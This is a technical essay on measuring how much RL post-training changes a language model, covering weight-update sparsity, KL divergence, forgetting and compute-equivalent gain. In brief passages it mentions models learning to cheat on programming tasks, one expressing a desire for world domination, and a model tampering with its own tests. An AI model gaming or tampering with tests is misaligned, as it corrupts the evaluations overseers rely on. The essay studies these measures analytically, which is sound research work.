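| A random 1% of weights move by 0.01, up or down at random | 1% | 100 | 1 | about 0.06 | nearly 1,000 |
| Every weight moves by 0.001, up or down at random | 100% | 1,000 | 1 | about 0.06 | 1,000 |
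| Every weight moves up by 0.001 | 100% | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three have the same L2 distance. The last has by far the largest spectral norm, because its small changes are all in the same direction and add up, and it has the lowest possible rank. An update can therefore look small by one measure and large by another, even before we consider its effect on the model.

### How many weights RL changes

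The share of weights changed has attracted the most attention. Mukherjee and colleagues, the source of the earlier figure of 86% unchanged for R1-Zero, found that training with seven algorithms across ten models changed about 5 to 30% of the weights, while ordinary SFT changed 85 to 94%. Some of the seven algorithms are not strictly RL. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

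The source of the training text seems to matter more than the type of loss. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers, with the pretraining loss and no advantages, left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. This fits the earlier calculation that a model's own text pushes its weights less than text from people does.

Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models scored at least as well as the originals, and more than 90% of their weights matched the original models' weights to within 0.00001. They concluded that RL trains a small subnetwork and leaves the rest of the model essentially unchanged.

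Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found a similar contrast but explained it differently. In their comparison, RL left 36 to 92% of the stored weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6 to 18.8%. They argue that RL makes small updates to most of the network and that rounding hides many of them.

### What rounding hides

Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the values that bfloat16 can represent are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight stored at 0.02 has to move by about half that gap, 0.00006, before it rounds to a different value. With a learning rate of 0.000003, as in R1-Zero's RL, the Adam optimizer typically moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step. The stored value would change only after about 20 steps in the same direction.

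Training software generally keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, so these small movements can accumulate. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured the effect in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each step about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes updates that change nearly all the weights in 32 bits but only about 1% of them in bfloat16.

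Zhu and colleagues tested the explanation by raising the learning rate, which made each change to the weights larger. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite an experiment by other researchers in which storing the weights in 32 bits mostly removed the sparsity but did not improve the model's performance.

The tolerance of 0.00001 that Mukherjee and colleagues used adds a further distortion, because bfloat16 values near zero are less than 0.00001 apart. A weight of 0.0005 could move by two representable steps, or 1.5% of its size, and still count as unchanged. For one model in their appendix, a much stricter tolerance lowers the share of weights counted as unchanged from 81% to 52%, but for another it lowers the share only from 68.5% to 68.1%.

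The evidence therefore favours Zhu and colleagues on whether most weights receive any push at all. However, the released model's behaviour depends on its stored weights, so if it is released in bfloat16, changes that rounding removed have no effect on what it writes. The sparsity is real in that sense, but it depends heavily on the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky note that RL usually needs a lower learning rate than SFT to remain stable, which may explain some of the contrast between the two.

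### Where the changes fall

Rounding doesn't explain why RL changes some weights and not others. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different groups had trained by RL from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, 55 to 60% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs had changed in both, compared with the 37 to 47% expected by chance.

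The team looked for what these weights have in common by approximating each matrix using only its strongest directions. They called the weights that are largest in this approximation "principal". RL changed principal weights less often than expected by chance and small weights more often. Rounding partly explains why small weights changed more often, because a small weight needs less movement to reach a new stored value. RL also barely changed the strongest directions, while SFT rotated them noticeably.

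Zhu and colleagues then rotated or reordered the weights in some layers of a model before RL, without changing the model's outputs. In those layers, the overlap between the locations of the weight changes and those in an ordinary run fell to chance level, while it stayed high in the other layers. Where RL changes the weights therefore depends on how the pretrained network happens to encode what it computes, as well as on what it computes.

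Two training runs can change the same weights in different directions. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the updates of two RL models layer by layer and found them nearly orthogonal, which means that knowing the direction of one update gives almost no information about the direction of the other. Changes to the same weights are therefore weak evidence that two models learned the same thing.

Rounding also causes problems for measures of rank. Mukherjee and colleagues reported that RL updates have more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, which suggests a change spread over almost every direction. Altaf (2026) points out in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* that random noise would give nearly the same result. Altaf counted the directions in an SFT update that were at least 1% as strong as the strongest, and found 97% of the maximum number, compared with 99.6% for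 random noise. Stable rank, which divides the squared L2 size by the squared spectral norm and so gives more weight to strong directions, was 4.5 times lower for the update than for noise. The two measures differ because the update had a few strong directions and many weak ones. In the RL stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, only 3% of the directions were stronger than anything rounding alone could have produced.

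### Training only a few weights

If RL normally changes few stored weights, it may need to change only a few. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, picked 1% of a model's weights at random, froze the rest and ran RL on mathematics and sorting tasks. They repeated this with 20 random selections that had almost no weights in common. Nearly all the runs matched or beat full training. Performance collapsed only when they trained 0.01% of the weights or less.

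The models had only 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and the learning rate was 0.0001 for the random 1% and 0.000001 for full training. If each weight moved in proportion to its learning rate, the restricted run changed 1% as many weights but moved each one 100 times as far. Its L1 distance would then be the same as that of full training, and its L2 distance would be ten times as large. Training 1% of the weights may be enough, but these runs do not show that a smaller overall movement is enough.

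In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) ran a similar test with the same learning rate in every condition. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights and evaluated it on 500 mathematics problems.

| Weights trained | Score after RL |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| A random 1% | 31.1% |
| A random 5% | 47.6% |
| The 0.1% with the highest Fisher values | 51.4% |
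| The 1% with the highest Fisher values | 55.0% |
| All | 56.4% |

A random 1% of the weights gave only a quarter of the improvement from full training, but the 1% to which the model's outputs were most sensitive gave nearly all of it. The difference in learning rates probably explains much of the disagreement with Adewuyi and colleagues, although the models and other settings also differed.

The same work gives a reason why most weights have small average gradients. A weight's average gradient is at most the strength of the training signal times √Fᵢ, and Fᵢ is small when changing the weight affects all the likely next words in much the same way. For instance, after "She drank a cup of", a weight that favours words for liquids would raise both "tea" and "coffee" and hardly alter the choice between them.

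The choice of optimizer matters even more for the share of weights changed. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not adjust the step for each weight. On Qwen3-8B, Adam changed 8.7% of the weights and SGD about 0.01%, but the two models averaged 69.5% and 70.0% respectively across six tests. By this measure, the Adam run did hundreds of times as much RL as the SGD run for practically the same gain in skill.

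### Thirteen trained parameters

Morris and colleagues went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, keeps the model's own weights frozen and trains a handful of new numbers that control an addition to them:

1. For each weight matrix W, it finds the two strongest directions. In standard notation these are UΣVᵀ.
2. It generates fixed random matrices P₁, P₂ and so on, which never change during training.
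3. It trains one number vᵢ for each random matrix. These numbers determine how the two directions recombine, and the result is added to W: W′ = W + UΣ(ΣᵢvᵢPᵢ)Vᵀ.
4. Many weight matrices can share the same numbers, so the total can be as low as one.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The RL runs used 7,500 problems, four answers per problem and three passes through the data. For each number of trained parameters, the team tried several learning rates and kept the best.

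| Parameters trained | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The update's 13 numbers take up 208 bits in 16-bit format. The run's 90,000 rewards could convey at most 90,000 bits, so the finished update kept no more than about 0.2% of that maximum. SFT worked best with at least a million trained parameters, which fits the argument that it also has to copy irrelevant details.

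The GSM8K figures need some caution. Elsewhere, Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 88.2%, and a model with 13 trained parameters from a different training set-up scores 91.8%, a gain of under 4 points instead of 15. They also attribute the 95% score to 10,000 parameters in one place and 120 in another. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training 196 raised it to 53.2%. Training the whole model raised it to 55.2%.

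Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen's pretraining may also have included problems similar to the test questions. RL would then only need to bring out solutions the model already knew. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to do equally well, and barely improved with fewer than five parameters. The team also raises the possibility that the model already had the knowledge and mainly had to learn a style, such as writing longer answers.

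Training only a few parameters can still change many weights. Before rounding, the 13 numbers could change close to 100% of the weights in the matrices they control, because the directions they recombine affect entries throughout each matrix. The update to each matrix nevertheless has a rank of at most 2. R1-Zero's update changed only 14% of the weights but had a much higher rank, judging by comparable RL updates, which have nearly full rank.

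TinyLoRA also works by recombining a matrix's strongest directions, which ordinary RL tends not to change. The pattern Zhu and colleagues found therefore describes what RL does when it can change any weight, but RL can work without following that pattern.

### The same distance with different effects

Two networks can have very different weights and still behave identically. Between layers, many simple networks apply ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z). Multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by c and the next layer's weights by 1/c therefore leaves every output the same.

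A network with two layers of one weight each, 2 and 3, turns an input of 1 into an output of 2 × 3 = 6. Multiplying the first weight by c = 10 and dividing the second by 10 gives 20 and 0.3, and the output is still 6. The L2 distance between the two versions is about 18, or about five times the L2 norm of the original weights. Language models usually use other functions in place of ReLU, but their attention layers contain pairs of matrices that can be rescaled in the same way. Rescaling a pair with c = 2 would change every non-zero weight in both matrices without affecting the model's output, because even bfloat16 normally stores the new weights exactly.

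Rescaling layers earns no reward, so there is little reason to expect it from RL, but it does change the effect of later updates. Adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the output by 0.2 in the original network and by 2 in the rescaled one. Two models that behave identically can therefore behave very differently after updates of the same size.

Altaf's experiments show that weight updates of the same size can have very different effects on a real language model. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 59.5% on GSM8K, and its actual post-training produced a working assistant that scored 64.5%. Altaf instead gave each main weight matrix in the base model a random update with the same L2 size as the real one, and the score fell to between 4% and 5%. When the random update also had the real one's singular values, and therefore the same spectral norm and rank, the score was 5.8%. None of these measures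 could have distinguished the real update from this second random one.

Another of Altaf's experiments bears more directly on dispositions. Altaf trained a model with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, then repeated the training after swapping the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs. On about 190 new pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, which is no better than chance. The two updates had the same size and nearly the same stable rank, and their main directions were about as similar as those from two ordinary runs with different random seeds. The weight measures therefore showed almost no trace of the learned preference, though that preference was modest.

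Even a small update, of rank 1, can alter a model's character. Weight distance is also a worse predictor of forgetting than KL divergence.

Fisher-weighted distance partly solves this problem because it accounts for the model's outputs. Its full form includes terms for pairs of weights. For a very small rescaling, these terms cancel the separate effects of the two layers, so the distance is zero, as it should be. The simpler form in the list above omits these terms and would still register a change. For small updates, half the square of the full distance approximately equals the KL divergence between the old and new models, so it may be easier to measure the change in outputs directly.

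### What to use for pretraining

A ratio also needs a figure for pretraining. The obvious one, the distance from the network's initial random weights, depends on an arbitrary starting point. A developer could pretrain the same network on the same text from two random starts and get models that behave alike but have unrelated weights.

Altaf found a possible example in OLMo 2 1B. The main released base version and the released SFT version have a cosine similarity of 0.00, so their weights point in unrelated directions. The SFT model apparently came from a different checkpoint, although Altaf has not confirmed why. Two unrelated sets of weights of equal size are about 1.4 times that size apart in L2 distance, while the SFT update itself was only 9.8% of the size of the weights. Two versions of nominally the same base model would therefore be about 14 times as far apart as a base model and its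 fine-tuned successor.

Dividing the change in the weights by the size of the pretrained weights means the measure doesn't depend on the random starting weights. By this measure, the RL stage changes the weights of OLMo 2 1B by less than 0.5%. But rescaling the weights also changes the denominator. For example, the pair of weights 20 and 0.3 computes the same function as the pair 2 and 3, but is more than five times as large.

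Continued pretraining is a fairer comparison because, like post-training, it starts from a trained model. Altaf measured three Qwen models that had received extensive further training on mathematics or code, and their updates were about as large as the original weights. For seven ordinary pairs of base and post-trained models, the updates were only 1 to 13% of the size of the weights. This favours the optimist, but the specialist models' larger updates came from learning mathematics and programming, which need not have changed their character much.

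## KL divergence from the base policy as the measure

KL divergence depends only on what the models output, unlike the distance between their weights. Rescaling two layers of a network without changing its output can move the weights far, but the KL divergence between the original and rescaled networks is zero. There is also evidence that KL divergence predicts how much of its earlier ability a model loses in training.

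### Two directions

KL divergence compares two probability distributions, and the result depends on which comes first. Let π₀ be the base policy and π the policy after RL. For one prompt, summing over every possible answer y:

- forward KL: KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log₂[π₀(y) / π(y)]
- reverse KL: KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log₂[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Forward KL averages over the base model's answers, so it is large when RL has made some of those answers very rare. Reverse KL averages over the new model's answers, so it is large when the new model often gives answers that the base model rarely gave. Both are zero if the policies are identical and positive otherwise. The result is in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

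Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and only C is correct. The base model gives them with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Partway through RL, the probabilities are 10%, 5% and 85%:

- forward: 0.5 × log₂(50/10) + 0.25 × log₂(25/5) + 0.25 × log₂(25/85) = 1.30 bits
- reverse: 0.1 × log₂(10/50) + 0.05 × log₂(5/25) + 0.85 × log₂(85/25) = 1.15 bits

| Policy | A | B | C (correct) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
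|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Partway through RL | 10% | 5% | 85% | 1.30 bits | 1.15 bits |
| Later | 0.1% | 0.05% | 99.85% | 6.2 bits | 1.98 bits |
| Only successes | 0% | 0% | 100% | infinite | 2 bits |

As the probability of the wrong answers approaches zero, reverse KL levels off at 2 bits and forward KL grows without limit. In practice forward KL stays finite because a network never assigns an answer a probability of exactly zero, but its value depends heavily on the smallest probabilities.

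A language model can produce far too many token sequences to list, but the KL for whole answers equals the average, over sampled answers, of the sum of the next-token KLs at each position. The answers are sampled from the base model for forward KL and from the new model for reverse KL. An average KL of 0.001 bits per token adds up to 5 bits over 5,000 tokens, roughly the length of R1-Zero's answers.

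Papers report KL per token and per answer, and the two figures can give different impressions. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured uncertainty instead of KL and found a similar conflict. After RL, the average uncertainty per token rose in some models, but their final answers varied less.

### Keeping only the successes

The last row of the table is what a developer gets by sampling from the base model and discarding every failure. If the base model succeeds at rate p, each successful answer becomes 1/p times as likely as before, so:

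reverse KL = log₂(1/p)

Restricting the base model to its successful answers, while keeping their relative probabilities, gives a policy whose reverse KL divergence from the base is log2(1/p) bits, where p is the base model's pass rate. This is 2 bits at a pass rate of 25% and 10 bits at a pass rate of 1 in 1,024. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that no policy that always succeeds can be closer to the base in reverse KL. Such a policy can be further away if it weights the successful answers differently from the base model.

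Suppose a base model writes a correct short proof 20% of the time, a correct long proof 5% of the time, and a wrong proof otherwise. Keeping only the correct proofs gives a model that writes short proofs 80% of the time and long ones 20% of the time, and its KL divergence from the base is 2 bits. Imitating a teacher who always writes the long proof gives a model that is just as accurate, but its KL divergence from the base is log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits.

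A similar calculation gives the minimum KL for partial success. R1-Zero's improvement from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME required an average reverse KL of at least 1.4 bits per problem. The actual figure is probably much higher, because the answers also became longer and changed in style.

Unlike compute or reward bits, KL usually changes if a developer reverses every reward. In the three-answer example, a policy that always fails is 0.4 bits from the base, compared with 2 bits for one that always succeeds.

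A developer can even move a policy without training it. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a scorer picks the best one. Papers often give the resulting reverse KL, in nats, as:

log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0.9 bits for n = 4, 2.6 bits for n = 16 and 8.5 bits for n = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the true KL. If a model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the true KL never exceeds 1 bit, however large n is. The formula is accurate when the model is very unlikely to write the same answer twice and no two answers get the same reward. With a pass-or-fail reward, the KL cannot exceed log₂(1/p).

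### RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues investigated why RL seemed to damage a model's existing skills less than SFT. They trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For SFT, they used correct answers from other sources, such as DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. For RL, they used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. A penalty would have kept the RL models close to the base model by design.

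They measured forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks, covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following, programming and working out what a pronoun refers to. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot policy, OpenVLA, to pick up a can in simulation, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

A lightly trained model learns little and forgets little, so comparing single runs would be misleading. The team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting each method achieved. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. SFT could reach similar performance, but only with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics.

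Finding out what determined the forgetting took far more runs than were practical with language models, so the team built a toy version. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell whether handwritten digits were even or odd. The network answered the even-or-odd questions by naming a digit, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different policies could be perfect. The team then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. They did about 500 runs per method, counting checkpoints saved during training.

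Forward KL from the original network, measured on the digits, predicted the loss on clothing with an R² of 0.96. R² is the share of the variation a fitted curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. The RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve. The fit was weaker in the language models, with an R² of 0.71.

| Predictor of forgetting in the toy task | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
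| Total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Change in internal activations, L1 | 0.52 |

Every number in this table comes from the toy network, not from a language model. For language models, Shenfeld and colleagues give an R² only for KL, and not for the sparsity of the update, which they attribute to bfloat16 rounding. Fisher-weighted distance did poorly even though they calculated the Fisher values on the old task. This may be because it approximates KL only for small updates.

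KL and forgetting might have risen together only because both increase with more training. To test this, the team varied the KL while keeping the training method the same. For each digit image, they worked out which perfectly accurate labels were closest to the original network's guesses. If the network gave a picture of a 4 a 30% chance of being a 4, a 20% chance of being an 8 and a 50% chance of being odd, these "oracle" labels would be 4 in 60% of cases and 8 in 40%. SFT on the oracle labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network did about as well as RL itself. The outputs the network learned therefore mattered more than whether it learned them through RL or SFT.

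### Why on-policy training stays close

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to find out whether RL stays close to the base policy because the model trains on its own answers or because it also learns from failures. GRPO and a simpler method that trained only on the model's own correct answers both stayed close to the base. SFT moved further away for the same accuracy, as did SimPO, which also learns from another model's wrong answers. This suggests that RL stays close because the model trains on its own answers.

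In the proof example, RL makes the model's existing successes more likely, so it tends towards the mix of 80% short proofs and 20% long ones, while SFT moves the model towards whatever the teacher wrote. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the successful policy closest to the base, but they acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet those conditions.

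The proof also concerns reverse KL, whereas forward KL was the best predictor of forgetting. For a policy that always succeeds, forward KL is infinite unless the base model always succeeded too. The theory therefore explains why RL keeps reverse KL small, but not why forward KL should predict forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues say they still lack a mechanism for this.

"Forward" and "reverse" can also refer to the KL divergence between the model and a training target. SFT minimizes forward KL from the target to the model, and RL with a KL penalty minimizes reverse KL. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) simulated both with bell curves in *Retaining by Doing*. When the model was a single curve, minimizing reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting. This matches the usual expectation, since reverse KL can concentrate the model on one kind of answer and make it abandon the rest. When the model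 had separate curves for old and new knowledge, reverse KL moved the new curve and left the old one largely intact, while forward KL took probability from the old one.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result for old and new behaviours that overlap very little, provided the RL target includes the old behaviour. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, however, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did. This is a reason to be cautious about much longer RL on unfamiliar tasks, the case that worries pessimists.

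### Replications and challenges

Others have confirmed that RL often causes less forgetting than SFT. Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge, SFT raised its score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases.

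*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found negligible forgetting of instruction following in models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers and then given further RL. *GFT* (2026) made a smaller comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, and SFT again produced the largest KL divergence and the most forgetting.

The claim that KL determines how much a model forgets has held up less well. Chen and colleagues estimated forward KL on 100 examples per task for their two smallest models. The table gives some of their results.

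| Model and new task | Method | Forward KL | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 points |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | SFT on its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | SFT on its own correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 points |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | SFT on a larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 points |
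| Llama 1B, Countdown | GRPO | 70.6 | none |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | SFT on a larger model's answers | 1,254.7 | 24.2 points |

For each model and task, GRPO had the lowest KL and the least forgetting, but the pattern was much weaker across tasks. A KL of 70.6 on Countdown came with no forgetting, while a KL of 3.0 on general knowledge came with a 14-point loss. The overall correlation was 0.52, so a straight line would account for only about 27% of the variation. The correlation is also uncertain because there were only 18 results and a few enormous values for Countdown. Some later theory still builds on the relationship, including *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), where it is an assumption.

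Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found another exception. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, once with GRPO and once with evolution strategies, and tracked its common-sense score. With evolution strategies, KL rose as the score fell about 10% from its best level. With GRPO, the score stayed stable across a wide range of KL values. The GRPO run included a small KL penalty, which complicates the comparison but doesn't explain why the remaining variation in KL was unrelated to forgetting.

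A more basic challenge is that the SFT runs in these comparisons may have been badly tuned. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated several of them with lower learning rates and smaller batches. In one case, these settings lowered performance on a new tool-use task by 1 point but preserved 9 points on older tasks. In the general-knowledge experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, retuned SFT matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. However, an on-policy form of SFT worked over a wider range of settings and did better on American bar exam questions.

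Joshi and colleagues did not report KL, so their results could fit the KL account if the lower learning rate also kept KL small. The results are evidence against the idea that only on-policy training can preserve old skills. Joshi and colleagues also found that the L1 and L2 size of the weight change did not predict severe forgetting, which agrees with the toy table.

KL also depends on factors that have little to do with the choice between RL and SFT. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, found that KL increased with LoRA rank in short GRPO runs. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Gemma model forgot much more than a Qwen model after SFT on answers from a larger Qwen model, probably because the Qwen student was already more like its teacher. The Qwen student even beat the RL models on one science test outside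 its training.

### The choice of prompts

KL is an average over prompts, so the KL between two models depends on which prompts are used. If RL moves a model by 10 bits on programming problems and not at all on anything else, its KL is 10 bits on a set of programming prompts and 0.1 bits on a set in which 1% of the prompts are about programming.

To study forgetting, the most natural choice would be to measure KL on prompts from the old tasks. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if a model has learned an old task perfectly, the later increase in its loss on that task equals the forward KL on the task's data. KL on those prompts is therefore more or less the same quantity as forgetting. Consistent with this, *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that penalizing this KL, using old data or text the model generated itself, prevented most forgetting.

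RL's Razor is more surprising because it predicts how much performance a model loses on old tasks from the KL divergence on the new one. This makes the measure practical, since nobody can list everything a language model could do before fine-tuning. But it works only if the change on the new task indicates how much the model has changed elsewhere. Penalizing KL also does not always help. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained chat models on news-style and biomedical documents. With ordinary fine-tuning, the models lost about as much ability in instruction following, mathematics and programming with a KL penalty as without one.

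KL divergence can reveal a change in a model's dispositions only if the prompts give those dispositions a chance to appear. In Anthropic's cheating experiment, both models learned to cheat on programming tasks, so their KL from the original model on those tasks might be similar. Only one of them expressed a desire for world domination when asked what it wanted, and KL on those questions could reflect that difference. But someone would first have to think of asking the questions, and could then read the answers instead of measuring KL.

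### Forgetting and character

Most of the forgetting benchmarks test skills, not dispositions, so the R² of 0.71 is not evidence that KL predicts changes in character.

The tests used by Chen et al. and Joshi et al. come somewhat closer, because they include refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to bypass a model's safety training. Joshi et al. found that performance on these tests fell along with programming and mathematics when SFT was too aggressive, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. The models may have become more willing to help with harm, or just worse at writing proper answers in general.

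KL also gives a lot of weight to harmless changes. Suppose a base model opens one answer in 1,000 with "Okay", and RL makes it do so every time. This change has a reverse KL of about 10 bits, the same as making the model always play a character that it used to play in one conversation out of 1,000. Length has a similar effect, because an answer twice as long has twice the total KL at the same KL per token.

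*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5-32B before and after RL on competition mathematics to show where such changes occur. It uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure related to KL that is the same in both directions and stays finite when a sampling rule excludes unlikely tokens. One RL method left the probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of token positions, and another at more than 98%. The differences were largest near the start of an answer, with a smaller rise near the end that the team links to formatting and deciding when to stop. SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions.

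The few positions that RL changed were important for accuracy. When the team replaced a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the RL model's choices as it wrote an answer, its accuracy rose towards that of the RL model. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the RL model's answers removed the improvement. An average KL divergence over all tokens mostly covers positions that RL didn't change, and it doesn't distinguish a crucial step in the reasoning from a new way of formatting the answer.

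Reverse KL is an average over rollouts, so changes in rare behaviour add little to it. If RL raises the rate at which a model tampers with its tests from one rollout in 1,000 to one in 100, the tenfold increase adds only about 0.02 bits. The new habit of writing "Okay" adds 500 times as much.

A small KL still limits how much any behaviour can have changed on the prompts tested, because the KL for whole answers is never smaller than the KL for a yes-or-no fact about them, such as whether the model tampered with its tests. With a reverse KL of 1 bit, a behaviour that occurred in 0.1% of the base policy's answers can occur in at most about 17% of the trained policy's answers. At 10 bits, it could occur every time. A 5,000-token answer reaches 10 bits with an average difference of 0.002 bits per token, so this limit is unlikely to rule out much after a long run of RL on reasoning.

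### Pretraining from a random start

To compute a ratio of RL to pretraining, one could also measure the KL divergence between the pretrained model and the random network it started as. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random network that treats them as equally likely has about 16.6 bits of uncertainty per token. DeepSeek-V3-Base has about 2.2 bits, if its probabilities are accurate. KL(pretrained ‖ random) is therefore about 14.4 bits per token, or 72,000 bits over 5,000 tokens.

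Nobody appears to have published the matching figure for R1-Zero's RL. If it were 50 bits over an answer of that length, RL would amount to 0.07% of pretraining. But the 72,000 bits mostly reflect learning which tokens are common and how they fit together. By Ord's estimate, token frequencies alone account for about 5 bits per token. Measuring the KL divergence in the other direction is no better, because the random network then has to generate the text, and the result depends mainly on how low a probability the pretrained model assigns to nonsense.

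A random network also has no honesty or willingness to cheat that pretraining could have altered, so its distance from the pretrained model is a poor standard for judging changes in character. As with weight change, further pretraining would be a fairer comparison. A developer could give one copy of a model RL and another copy more human text, then compare each copy's KL from the original on the same prompts. This would still not show how RL compares with the original pretraining, which gave the model its human character.

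## Compute-equivalent gain as the measure

A developer deciding whether RL was worthwhile cares more about how much it improved the model than about how much it changed the model. Compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures this improvement as the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match it.

If the ratio of RL to pretraining is meant to show which stage matters more, it makes sense to compare what the stages achieve, since a stage that uses less compute can achieve more. Compute-equivalent gain (CEG) also handles cases where counting compute would be misleading. An RL run with a learning rate of zero has a CEG of 1, meaning no gain, and a run with reversed rewards would normally have a CEG below 1.

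### From a score to an amount of compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate CEG in four steps:

1. Pretrain a model with compute C and measure its score.
2. Add the method under study and measure the score again.
3. Estimate C′, the pretraining compute that would have reached the higher score without the method.
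4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a pretrained model scores 40% on a test, and each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 10 points. RL using 1% as much compute as pretraining raises the score to 47%. Gaining those 7 points from pretraining alone would take 10^0.7, or about 5, times the compute, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is about 5.

The ratio of RL to pretraining also depends on which quantity is compared. The ratio of compute used is 0.01. Measured by effect, the ratio is 4, because RL improved the model as much as the compute of four more pretraining runs would have. In points above random guessing, RL added 7 and pretraining added 15, a ratio of 0.47. None of these ratios accounts for RL's dependence on pretraining, even though the same RL would have achieved almost nothing on a network with random weights.

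A second definition of CEG is how much compute a method saves at the same performance. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a CEG of 2 means reaching the same loss with half the compute. Davidson and colleagues point out that the two definitions agree only if the method helps equally at every scale. Many methods help more at some scales than at others. Asking a model to reason step by step, for example, usually helps large models more than small ones.

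### Estimates from 2023

Before OpenAI released o1, Davidson and colleagues surveyed methods for improving a model after pretraining, such as giving it tools, changing its prompts or fine-tuning it on better data. They ran no experiments of their own. Instead, they usually looked for a published case in which a small model with the method outscored a larger model without it, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the method's CEG. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the CEG was more than 20.

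| Method | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
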